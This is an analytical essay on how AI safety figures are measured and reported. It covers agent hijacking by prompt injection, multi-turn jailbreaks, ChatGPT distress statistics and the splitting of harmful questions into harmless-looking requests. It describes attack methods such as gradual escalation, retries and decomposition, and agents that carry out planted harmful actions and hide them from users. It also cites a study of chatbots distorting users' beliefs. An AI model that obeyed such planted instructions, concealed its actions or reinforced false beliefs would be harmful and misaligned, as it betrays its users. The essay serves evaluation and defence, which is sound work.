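In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but met both conditions in only about half of those. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply that harmful actions occurred in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the headline success rate. Concealment matters because a user who notices quickly may be able to undo the damage. But if the agent has already emailed a password to a stranger, admitting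 it afterwards may not help much.

### Tasks that do unequal harm

An average success rate over scenarios gives a harmless prank the same weight as the theft of a company's files. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined this problem in an early test of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each scenario paired a legitimate user task with a malicious one. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks. These included sending an innocuous email, running a malicious program, and a long sequence of stealing files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand.

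Success rates varied widely between tasks. Stealing data succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage than the innocuous email. The malicious program had a high success rate and could give an attacker a way into the user's computer for further attacks. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately as well as the average.

When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the average would have come close to 100%, so some attacks must have been very unlikely to succeed. A company worried mainly about file theft would need to know whether attacks of that kind were among them, and neither average shows this.

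### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks measures its resistance to known attacks. Real attackers can look for new ones, so the results may make the model seem much safer than it is. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack against one model succeeded in 11% of cases. After red-teamers developed new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded in 81% of cases on user tasks the red-teamers had not practised on.

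Something similar happened with Opus 4.5. An automated attacker had failed completely against it in computer use when the model reasoned at length first. Anthropic then obtained a stronger version of the attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 28% of attempts and breached 11 of 14 scenarios, according to the Anthropic card for Opus 4.6.

Results also depend on which models the attacks first succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all the models. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. A list drawn mostly from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. Gray Swan's newer benchmark partly avoids this by selecting attacks that work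 on several models, but this tends to leave out weaknesses specific to one model.

Opus 5 has probably faced less pressure of this kind than its low rates suggest. Anthropic was still setting up a live contest against it when the system card came out. The coding attacker had trained on earlier models, and the browser test appears to reuse attacks that red-teamers developed against Opus 4.7.

The tests give attackers other unrealistic advantages. Anthropic's automated attacker could practise on the test scenarios, and participants in the Arena could see the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack. An outsider planting text on a website usually knows neither the agent's task nor its tools, and each further attempt risks detection. These advantages raise the measured rates while stale attacks lower them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The rates are more useful for comparing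 models under the same attacks than for predicting how often an agent will be hijacked in ordinary use.

### How the press, buyers and standards bodies used the figures

News reports have drawn very different conclusions depending on which figure they used. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that the model fell to strong attacks "alarmingly often", citing a 63% success rate within 100 attempts. The Opus 4.6 card corrects grading errors in that benchmark, counts only instructions planted by third parties, and reports a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning. Later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* relied on zero breaches in 129 environments.

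That zero applies only when "auto mode", which scans incoming material for planted instructions and blocks dangerous actions, is switched on. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of real browsing, the true share of scenarios with a breach could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A month after the release, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relayed a security researcher's report of an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. It targets a coding agent, so it doesn't contradict the browser result. The 80% is the success rate of one chosen attack, but a single such attack can do a lot of damage before the developer blocks it.

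By the 200th attempt at prompt injection against Opus 4.6 in computer use, attacks had succeeded at least once in 11 of the 14 scenarios (78.6%), but more than 80% of individual attempts still failed. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that "By the 200th attempt, the breach rate hits 78.6%", which wrongly suggests that attempts had become more likely to succeed.

When Opus 4.8 came out, VentureBeat led with the 31.5% attempt rate but argued that it counted in Anthropic's favour, because competitors had published nothing comparable. OpenAI had given GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on one type of connection, but that score cannot be converted into Anthropic's rates. VentureBeat advised buyers to ask for rates for each setting, with and without safeguards, and to check which safeguards they would get. Opus 4.8's 0.5% browser rate, for example, applies to Anthropic's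 own products and not to software other companies build on the model.

It also told buyers to run their own tests and set a pass threshold, but didn't specify whether the threshold should apply to attempts or scenarios. With safeguards, attackers succeeded in 2.09% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8, and at least once in 37.5% of the scenarios. A buyer with a 5% threshold would accept the model based on attempts but reject it based on scenarios.

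CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes from the Arena that hijacking remains a challenge for anyone deploying agents, because every model was breached. It also concludes that comparative tests can help users choose a model, because the models differed sharply. The first conclusion is based on the number of models breached, and the second on the number of successful attacks against each.

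### Attempt, scenario or a year of use

The attempt is the most useful unit for widely spread attacks. If an attacker plants instructions on a web page that 100,000 agents each read once, a success rate of 0.2% would mean about 200 hijacked agents. That is an average over many possible attacks, most of which would probably hijack hardly any agents, while a few would hijack thousands. The scenario rate is more informative when an attacker has picked one company and can keep sending it emails, provided the test allows about as many attempts as the company would fail to notice.

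A company probably most wants to know how likely its agent is to do serious damage over a year. Neither rate measures this, because it also depends on how many planted instructions the agent encounters. If each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of success, an agent that encounters five a year has about a 1% chance of being hijacked at least once, while one that encounters 500 has a 63% chance. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even low rates matter for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day, although most of those inputs will be harmless.

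The risk also depends on the agent's tasks. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts in one computer-use scenario and never in the other 13. The 0.54% average therefore greatly understates the risk for a company whose agent does that kind of task all day, and probably overstates it for other companies. Estimating yearly harm would require success rates for the agent's actual tasks, the number of attacks it encounters and the likely harm from each kind of hijacking. System cards can provide only rough success rates for those tasks. Developers that scan live traffic for planted instructions, as Anthropic does in many of its products, could help estimate the number of attacks by publishing how often they find such instructions.

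## Multi-turn jailbreak studies: conversations and retries

A multi-turn jailbreak spreads an attack over a conversation. Researchers call each exchange a turn, and they usually count the conversation as one success if the model gives the harmful answer. These attacks tend to achieve more goals than single prompts do, but it is hard to tell why. The context from earlier exchanges may lead the model to give an answer it would otherwise refuse, or a five-turn conversation may simply give the attacker five chances. A service needs a monitor that reads whole conversations if context is responsible, but if the extra chances are, it could judge each exchange separately and act against accounts that keep getting refused.

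The best-known result comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Li, Han and colleagues reported that human testers using several turns succeeded on more than 70% of goals from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Reported success rates for automated single-turn attacks on the same defences had been in the single digits. Li, Han and colleagues concluded that such automated attacks are an insufficient test of real-world misuse, which seems right. But the study replaced programs with people and single prompts with conversations, and it let the testers keep trying, so the result can't show which change mattered most.

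### Evidence that context helps

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) tested an automated attacker on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The attacker disguises a harmful request and, if that fails, uses the model's reply to write a follow-up. It succeeded on 35% of requests with one turn and 86% with up to five. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the attacker gradually steering the conversation, and suggest that long exchanges wear down the model's defences.

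Extra chances could explain nearly all of the increase. If every request had a 35% chance of success on each turn, five independent turns would succeed on 1 − 0.65^5, or 88%, of requests. The actual figure for independent turns would be lower because some requests are harder than others. Context, or the attacker's ability to learn from refusals, may therefore also have contributed, but the two percentages aren't enough to determine how much.

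*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) compared conversations with single prompts for the same harmful requests, and tried each once. Conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points. The conversations followed fixed scripts, so the attacker couldn't adapt to refusals. However, the benchmark includes only conversations that had already worked on test models, and a different attack program wrote the single prompts. Some of the gap may come from this selection and from the conversations being better written.

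*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) used a better control. It compared a single direct request, the same request repeated with minor rewording after each refusal, and FITD, an attack that leads up to the request gradually.

| Method | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeated request | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
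| Gradual conversation (FITD) | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repeating the request barely helped, even though it produced conversations of similar length. In another experiment, the researchers changed the order of the preparatory messages but kept the number of turns fixed. On Llama 3, the planned order succeeded on 82% of goals and a random order on 48%. On Mistral, both orders succeeded on every goal.

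These results are the strongest evidence that context matters, but they may understate how well retrying works. The repeated requests came in the same conversation, with the model's refusal still in its input. Retrying in a fresh conversation might succeed more often, since sampling many separate responses to a plain request worked much better in the benchmark tests described earlier.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of context by removing one earlier exchange at a time from successful jailbreak conversations and having the model answer the same final message again. The new answer was harmless in 47.1% of cases. Chance probably accounts for part of that figure, because a model may comply with a request once and refuse it the next time. Generating a second answer with nothing removed would show how large that part is. The method can also miss an effect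 of context when either of two exchanges is enough to prepare the model, because removing one leaves the other in place.

### Evidence for a strong opening

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *PsychJail* that successes came early in the conversation, which suggests that context did not have to build up slowly. They trained an attacker to use persuasion techniques and gave it up to five turns for each of 543 requests. When the attacker succeeded, it took an average of 1.20 to 1.37 turns, depending on the model.

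| Model | Success within one turn | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% |

The second turn added a lot, even though the low average suggests that the conversation hardly mattered. On Mistral, the first turn succeeded on 63% of requests, and the second succeeded on 76% of those that remained. Independent retries should do worse on the remaining requests, since most of the easy ones have already succeeded. So something about the second turn helped, whether the context or the attacker's response to the refusal. On Llama, the second turn succeeded on only 34% of the remaining requests, and the third on 7% of those still left.

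The attacker had also learned to succeed early. Its training reward divided the score for a harmful reply by the turn number, so success on the second turn received half the reward of success on the first. When Feng and colleagues removed this incentive for one model, the success rate fell from 93.0% to 90.4% and successes came later. An attacker trained to build up gradually to a harmful request might show a very different pattern.

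The multi-turn attacker's first message alone succeeded on about 66% of requests, close to the 64% average for the best single-turn attack in the same study. With up to five turns, the attacker averaged 87%, so nearly all of its reported lead over single-turn attacks came from the later turns.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested three much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on five harmful goals each, in conversations of up to ten rounds. Jailbreaks succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three in the first round and one in the second. In the others, the models usually refused more firmly as the conversation went on, contrary to AutoAdv's account of worn-down defences.

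With 15 conversations, the 27% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The attacker was also poorly suited to long conversations because its training examples were single prompts. In earlier tests with 30 rounds, it gradually stopped pursuing its goal and began thanking the other model for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations and told the attacker to stay on task, but its attacks may still have been weaker in later rounds than in the first. The success rate also depends on the unit, since the four successes are 27% of the conversations but about 4% of the roughly 112 replies that the judges scored.

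*One-Shot is Enough* (2025) turned the human conversations from the 2024 study into single prompts. These succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. The attacks can therefore work without a back-and-forth with the model. But each prompt still contains material from the conversation, so context may matter even without separate turns. People also developed the original attacks through conversation, and might not have found them otherwise.

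### Separating prompts, control and budget

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) splits multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts. One part writes the prompts, another repairs prompts that failed, and a control rule decides whether to continue, retry, start over or stop. This let the researchers change one part, the judge or the number of tries while keeping the rest fixed.

They ran five published attacks on 159 HarmBench goals. Each attack first used settings based on its original paper, with up to 50 interactions per goal, and then a common limit of ten interactions with no restarts. The researchers also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule under which three judges had to agree. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

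| Attack | Original settings and judge | Ten interactions, own judge | Original settings, three judges agree | Ten interactions, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

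Crescendo came last under the original settings and second under the strictest ones. Chain of Attack's success depended heavily on extra tries, while FITD's depended mostly on a lenient judge. Requiring three judges to agree may exclude some real successes, so the last column may not be the most accurate. The ban on restarts also hurts attacks designed around restarting the most.

FITD's success rate depends on how replies are judged. Against GPT-4o, it fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when Zhang and colleagues required all three judges to agree. This weakens the strongest evidence for context, because Li, Wulianghai and colleagues used FITD as the gradual conversation in their comparison. If their judge was similarly lenient, part of FITD's advantage came from replies that were relevant but not harmful. Repeated direct requests would probably gain less from a lenient judge, since a flat refusal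 is easy to recognise.

Zhang and colleagues kept the budget and judges fixed and replaced parts of Crescendo with parts from the other attacks. Changing the prompt writer had the largest effect, while prompt repair and the control rule had moderate effects. The two strongest attacks both write each message after seeing the model's earlier replies, which may explain their success. Retries also helped. Repeated runs of the attack with one general strategy and some randomness eventually did about as well as an attack that used a different strategy each time.

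These experiments explain much of the difference between multi-turn attacks, but they can't show whether conversations work better than retries, because all five attacks use conversations and none is compared with ten separate single prompts.

### What makes a conversation harmful

Researchers also need a rule for turning several replies into one label. They can mark a conversation as harmful if any reply is harmful, judge only the final reply, or judge everything the model disclosed across the conversation. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues use the first rule, counting a success when at least one turn reaches the judge's threshold. Zhang and colleagues' framework lets a judge read either one reply or the whole history.

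Suppose the third of five replies contains dangerous instructions, and the model then refuses to continue. The conversation counts as harmful under the any-turn rule but harmless under the final-turn rule, although the user still has the instructions. If each of the five replies instead provides one harmless-looking part of the instructions, the conversation counts as harmless under both rules. A judge who considers all the replies together could catch the harm. Owiredu-Ashley's judges saw only the current reply, so they could easily have missed a gradual disclosure.

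Judging a conversation as a whole is hard because the judge has to separate what the model contributed from what the user already knew. A long conversation about a dangerous subject may also contain nothing useful to an attacker. Even a perfect judge of whole conversations can miss a task that someone has split across separate sessions.

Like the any-message rule, the any-turn rule makes false alarms more likely in longer conversations, and some judges produce many of them. Song and colleagues compared Llama Guard with human judgments and found that it wrongly flagged 60% of harmless results from a small DeepSeek model, but only 2.4% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Their conversations with the DeepSeek model had a success rate of 83% when scored by Llama Guard and 27% when scored by a judge based on GPT-4o mini.

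When an attack stops also affects the label. Many automated attacks stop at the first success, so the harmful reply is the final one and the any-turn and final-turn rules give the same label. But researchers then can't tell whether the model would have answered the follow-up questions a real attacker might need to ask, or what share of replies would be harmful over a full conversation.

A whole conversation can also be one attempt among many. Song and colleagues tested scripted conversations against GPT-4.1-mini, using Llama Guard to judge success, and found that 75% succeeded in one run and 88% succeeded at least once in ten runs. These are percentages of conversations, and the benchmark has about four conversations for each harmful request. The percentage of requests with at least one successful conversation would probably be higher still.

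Some attacks discard a refused exchange and continue from an earlier point, so the final transcript may show five turns with no refusals even though the model produced 20 replies. Researchers who count turns in the transcript would understate the attacker's effort, while the service's log would contain all 20 requests.

The attacking model may also refuse. In *ADVERSA*, it declined three times to write a message, all in conversations with Gemini. These rounds counted towards the ten-round limit although Gemini received nothing, which made Gemini look slightly more resistant than it was. In earlier tests, GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. A study that used GPT-4 as the attacker and counted those refusals as failed attacks would mostly measure GPT-4's safety training.

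### A fair comparison

A fair test would give every method the same number of model replies for each goal. With ten replies, researchers could compare these conditions:

| Condition | Attacker sees earlier replies | Model sees earlier exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate prompts, written in advance | No | No |
| Ten separate prompts, each revised after the last reply | Yes | No |
| Conversations with ten replies in total | Yes | Yes |

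Suppose the methods succeed on 40%, 60% and 65% of the goals, in the order of the table. Learning from replies would then add 20 percentage points, and the model's memory of the conversation only five more. If the results were 40%, 45% and 65%, most of the gain would come from the model's memory instead. The current studies can't distinguish these cases because none includes all three methods.

Every reply should count against the budget, including refusals and replies in conversations the attacker later abandons. If the attacker refuses to write a message, the researchers should report this separately and let it try again, since the model under test hasn't replied. They should also put equal effort into developing the attacker for each condition. Otherwise, an attacker trained on single prompts could make conversational attacks look weak, as may have happened in *ADVERSA*.

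The judge should score each reply without knowing which condition produced it, and people should check a sample from every condition. A second score should cover everything disclosed across all ten replies. The separate prompts need this second score too, because an attacker can combine answers from different conversations.

Researchers should then report the share of goals achieved after each reply, from the first to the tenth. The share after the first reply shows how strong the opening is, and the later increases show how much each reply adds. For a service that suspends accounts after three refusals, the most useful figure would be the share of goals each method achieves before its third refusal.

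## Distress among ChatGPT users: messages and people

In a jailbreak study the user is the attacker, but chatbot companies also try to count users who may be harmed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users and the share of messages that show each of three kinds of distress in a week of ChatGPT use. The last column of the table combines those rates with a separate figure for how many messages people send.

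| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Flagged messages per flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 8.6 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5.1 |

The two suicide rates also use different definitions. A user counts if a conversation includes explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The test for messages is much looser and includes explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The gap between the rates would probably be wider than a factor of three if both used the same definition, because the looser one would add users and the stricter one would remove messages.

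### Flagged messages per flagged user

Suppose a service has U users who send an average of M messages a week. If r_m is the share of messages flagged and r_u the share of users flagged, there are r_m × M × U flagged messages and r_u × U flagged users. Dividing one by the other removes U:

flagged messages per flagged user = (r_m × M) / r_u

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 25.7 each. With 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users flagged for suicide, that works out to about 8.6 flagged messages per flagged user (0.0005 × 25.7 / 0.0015).

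These results are rough. OpenAI's rounding alone would allow from 1.7 to 5.9 messages for psychosis or mania. The 8.6 is probably too high, since its numerator includes vague messages from people whom the stricter user definition leaves out. OpenAI doesn't say whether its message rate covers ChatGPT's replies. If it does, the results double, because there are about twice as many messages per user.

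An average also hides the people most at risk. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI. They allege that the company's own system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20. Each flag applied to one message, so the rise is visible only when someone counts the flags across the account. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations in early 2025, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

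### "Extremely rare" and "over 1 million people"

OpenAI called the conversations behind these figures "extremely rare" but gave no rate per conversation. News outlets multiplied the user rates by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* gave totals of 1.2 million people for suicide and 560,000 for psychosis or mania, and ABC7 News put the suicide figure in its headline, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

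The contrast comes more from comparing a rate with a total than from comparing messages with people. The rate for users, 0.15%, still sounds small, and at 25.7 messages per user, 0.05% of messages is about ten million a week, a total that would have made an even more alarming headline.

Because these conversations are rare, small differences in method can change the estimates a lot, which OpenAI saw as a reason not to rely on live traffic alone. The company concentrated on training the model to reply better and testing it on difficult conversations. The total led people to ask for more than better replies. ABC7 News reported it alongside wrongful-death lawsuits and a federal inquiry into companion chatbots. The head of the Australian Psychological Society told The Daily Aus that AI should complement human care rather than replace it. A year later, SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats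 Weekly* (2026) quoted a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, who said, "We are in a public health emergency". The article's title also gives the number of people as the number of chats. A million people who each had at least one such conversation could easily have had several million between them.

The headlines are also imprecise about who the million people are. OpenAI's user rate excludes people who hint at suicidal thoughts without explicit signs of planning or intent. But OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and with such low base rates, false alarms could make up a large part of the total. The three categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Together they cover between 1.2 million and 3 million people a week.

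The time period matters as much as the unit of analysis. When 0.15% of a fixed set of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each time. The weekly rate doesn't show whether people are in a short crisis or in despair all year, and the two call for different help.

The figures also don't show that ChatGPT causes distress. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal, whatever the product does. To find out whether ChatGPT makes them better or worse, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who don't use it.

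### Replies that meet OpenAI's standard

OpenAI also published the share of replies that meet its own standard for sensitive conversations. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automatic grader found that 91% of replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the standard, up from 77% for the previous version. The share rose from 27% to 92% for other mental health emergencies, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

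These percentages measure the quality of the model's replies, not how many users are in distress. Even if every reply were perfect, 0.15% of users might still write about planning suicide in a given week. That share could even rise if better replies led people to confide more.

Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million also doesn't show how many people get a bad reply each week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It gives only relative improvements for ordinary traffic, such as 65% fewer substandard replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could be a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. With ten million flagged messages a week and one reply to each, the first would leave 350,000 substandard replies a week and the second 35,000.

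The standard is open to dispute, because clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% means that the model usually follows OpenAI's guidelines, but a given clinician might still object to more than 9% of its replies. The clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from this model than from the older GPT-4o, which is some evidence that the guidelines lead to better replies.

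A separate test covered long conversations in which users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. OpenAI based the conversations on real situations and again picked ones that were likely to make the model fail. It estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. How reassuring this is depends on whether the figure counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations contain no failure, 19 out of 20 such users receive no bad reply. If 95% of replies are good, and failures are independent, only about 60% of users would receive ten replies without a bad one.

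In May 2026 OpenAI extended this work beyond the single conversation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses when a later request might look harmless on its own. In tests where the risk emerged gradually, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within one long conversation and by 39% across several conversations. A score already at 95% can't rise by half, so these tests must have been harder than the earlier one, or OpenAI must have calculated the results differently.

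The May update gave no new estimates of how many users are in distress. The percentages from October 2025 still seem to be the latest.

### Anthropic's count of conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the conversation as their unit to study a different kind of harm, which they call disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief that their colleagues are spying on them, decide whether a partner is "toxic", or write every message in a courtship for the user to send unchanged.

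The sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment, and also rated warning signs such as dependence on the chatbot or a personal crisis.

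| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 0.3% |

The researchers looked for actual effects in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the second row divided by the first (63%) is not the share of severe cases that did damage. They regard the second and third rows as minimums, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

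The classifier's accuracy is harder to judge. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that figure would include any "moderate" conversations that it rated "severe". A modest number of such mistakes could inflate the severe rate considerably. The first filter had the opposite effect, because it missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

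About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate therefore depends partly on how much people use Claude for programming.

Because of privacy limits, the researchers could analyze only single transcripts. The 0.076% corresponds to roughly 1,140 conversations, which could have come from as many people or from far fewer who kept returning. This gap is serious because Sharma, McCain and colleagues argue that the effects compound over time. The 0.3% for severe vulnerability is also a share of conversations, so it doesn't show that Claude's users are in more distress than ChatGPT's. The definitions differ as well.

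For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers estimate that 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. They conclude that developers should design AI to support people's autonomy, and that training on users' immediate preferences may work against this. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a company that measured harm by complaints would miss much of it.

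### California's count of notifications

California will soon require a count in another unit, the crisis referral. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and, from 1 July 2027, report each year how many referrals they issued.

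The report will count notifications rather than people or messages. At the October 2025 rates, ChatGPT would show more than 500 million notifications a year worldwide if it showed one for every message flagged for suicide, and about 62 million if it showed one per flagged user per week. A low count could mean that few users are in distress, or that the operator is bad at noticing them. The law limits the report to this count and a description of the operator's protocols, so it won't include the number of users or conversations needed to calculate a rate.

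An earlier draft of the law would have been more informative. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The second count would have measured something the chatbot did wrong, whereas the enacted version counts how often a safeguard appeared.

When an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Few teenagers would see it, since Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of them chat for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is a poor guide to how much those few use ChatGPT. If 2% of teenagers spent four hours a day on it, they would account for nearly a third of a 15-minute average.

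*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), a California law signed in September 2026 and named after Adam Raine, replaces the reminder with default limits for minors of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. It leaves the notification count unchanged. The limits start on 1 July 2027, but the deletion of the reminder has no delayed start, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. That appears to leave six months with neither the reminder nor the limits.

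The daily limit changes the unit from a session to a child's total use of one company's chatbots. Adam spent almost four hours a day on ChatGPT before his death, according to court documents cited by The Daily Aus. If he spread that time over several sessions, a three-hour reminder might never have appeared, but a two-hour daily limit would have applied. A teenager could still get around the limit by switching to another company's chatbot.

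The new law also covers credible and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents, but the law's text lets them offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead.

ChatGPT's existing parental alerts may depend on an account's history. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) that only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations produced any. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. The testers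 said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. If the alerts need weeks of history, they might catch a slow decline like Adam's but would come too late for a teenager whose first conversation is about an immediate crisis.

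## Covert misuse benchmarks: judging a user's whole history

An account's history can also reveal deliberate misuse that no single message shows. Someone who wants help that a model would refuse can split the task into requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers elsewhere. Researchers call this decomposition. Stateful monitoring is meant to catch it by keeping a record of earlier requests and judging them together. Studies since 2025 have measured how much decomposition helps an attacker and how much better monitoring works when it judges users instead of requests.

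### What a single request leaves out

A person who applies for remote jobs under a false identity needs a cover letter and good answers to interview questions, just as honest applicants do. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from a fraud that OpenAI reported. If the fraudster and an honest applicant send the same words, a classifier whose only input is those words must classify both requests the same way, so it can't block the fraudster without also blocking the honest applicant.

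A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because the difference between the two people isn't in the text. Judging the reply together with its prompt, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, wouldn't either, since the reply is an ordinary cover letter.

### Fifty questions and misuse uplift

To measure how much decomposition helps, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues needed questions that guarded models refuse and weaker, freely available models can't answer. An attacker has no reason to split up a question that the guarded model answers directly, and doesn't need the guarded model if a weak one already knows the answer. Existing tests met neither requirement well. For example, two Claude models refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

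The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 that three strong models answered the same way, then narrowed those to the 1,227 that Claude refused. Finally, they kept only the questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. They treated the strong models' agreed answer as correct, so any mistake all three shared would also count as correct.

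The study assumes that an attacker has a weak model without safeguards and can also send requests to a strong, guarded one. It defines misuse uplift as what the guarded model adds:

misuse uplift = success rate with the guarded model − success rate with the weak model alone

The table gives the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly. Each attack could call the guarded model up to twelve times per question.

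| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had its largest advantage over jailbreaks against GPT-5, which refused the direct questions most reliably, and no advantage against Gemini, which answered most of them. GPT-5 still answered only 48.3% of the split requests, evidently because many of them didn't look harmless enough.

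The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% measures how far splitting gets around GPT-5's refusals. The uplift is smaller because it is the gain over the weak model, which did little better than guess. If each question has four options, guessing gets about 25% right, so the uplift from GPT-5 is about 26 percentage points. Asking GPT-5 directly gives a negative uplift, because a refusal scores worse than a guess.

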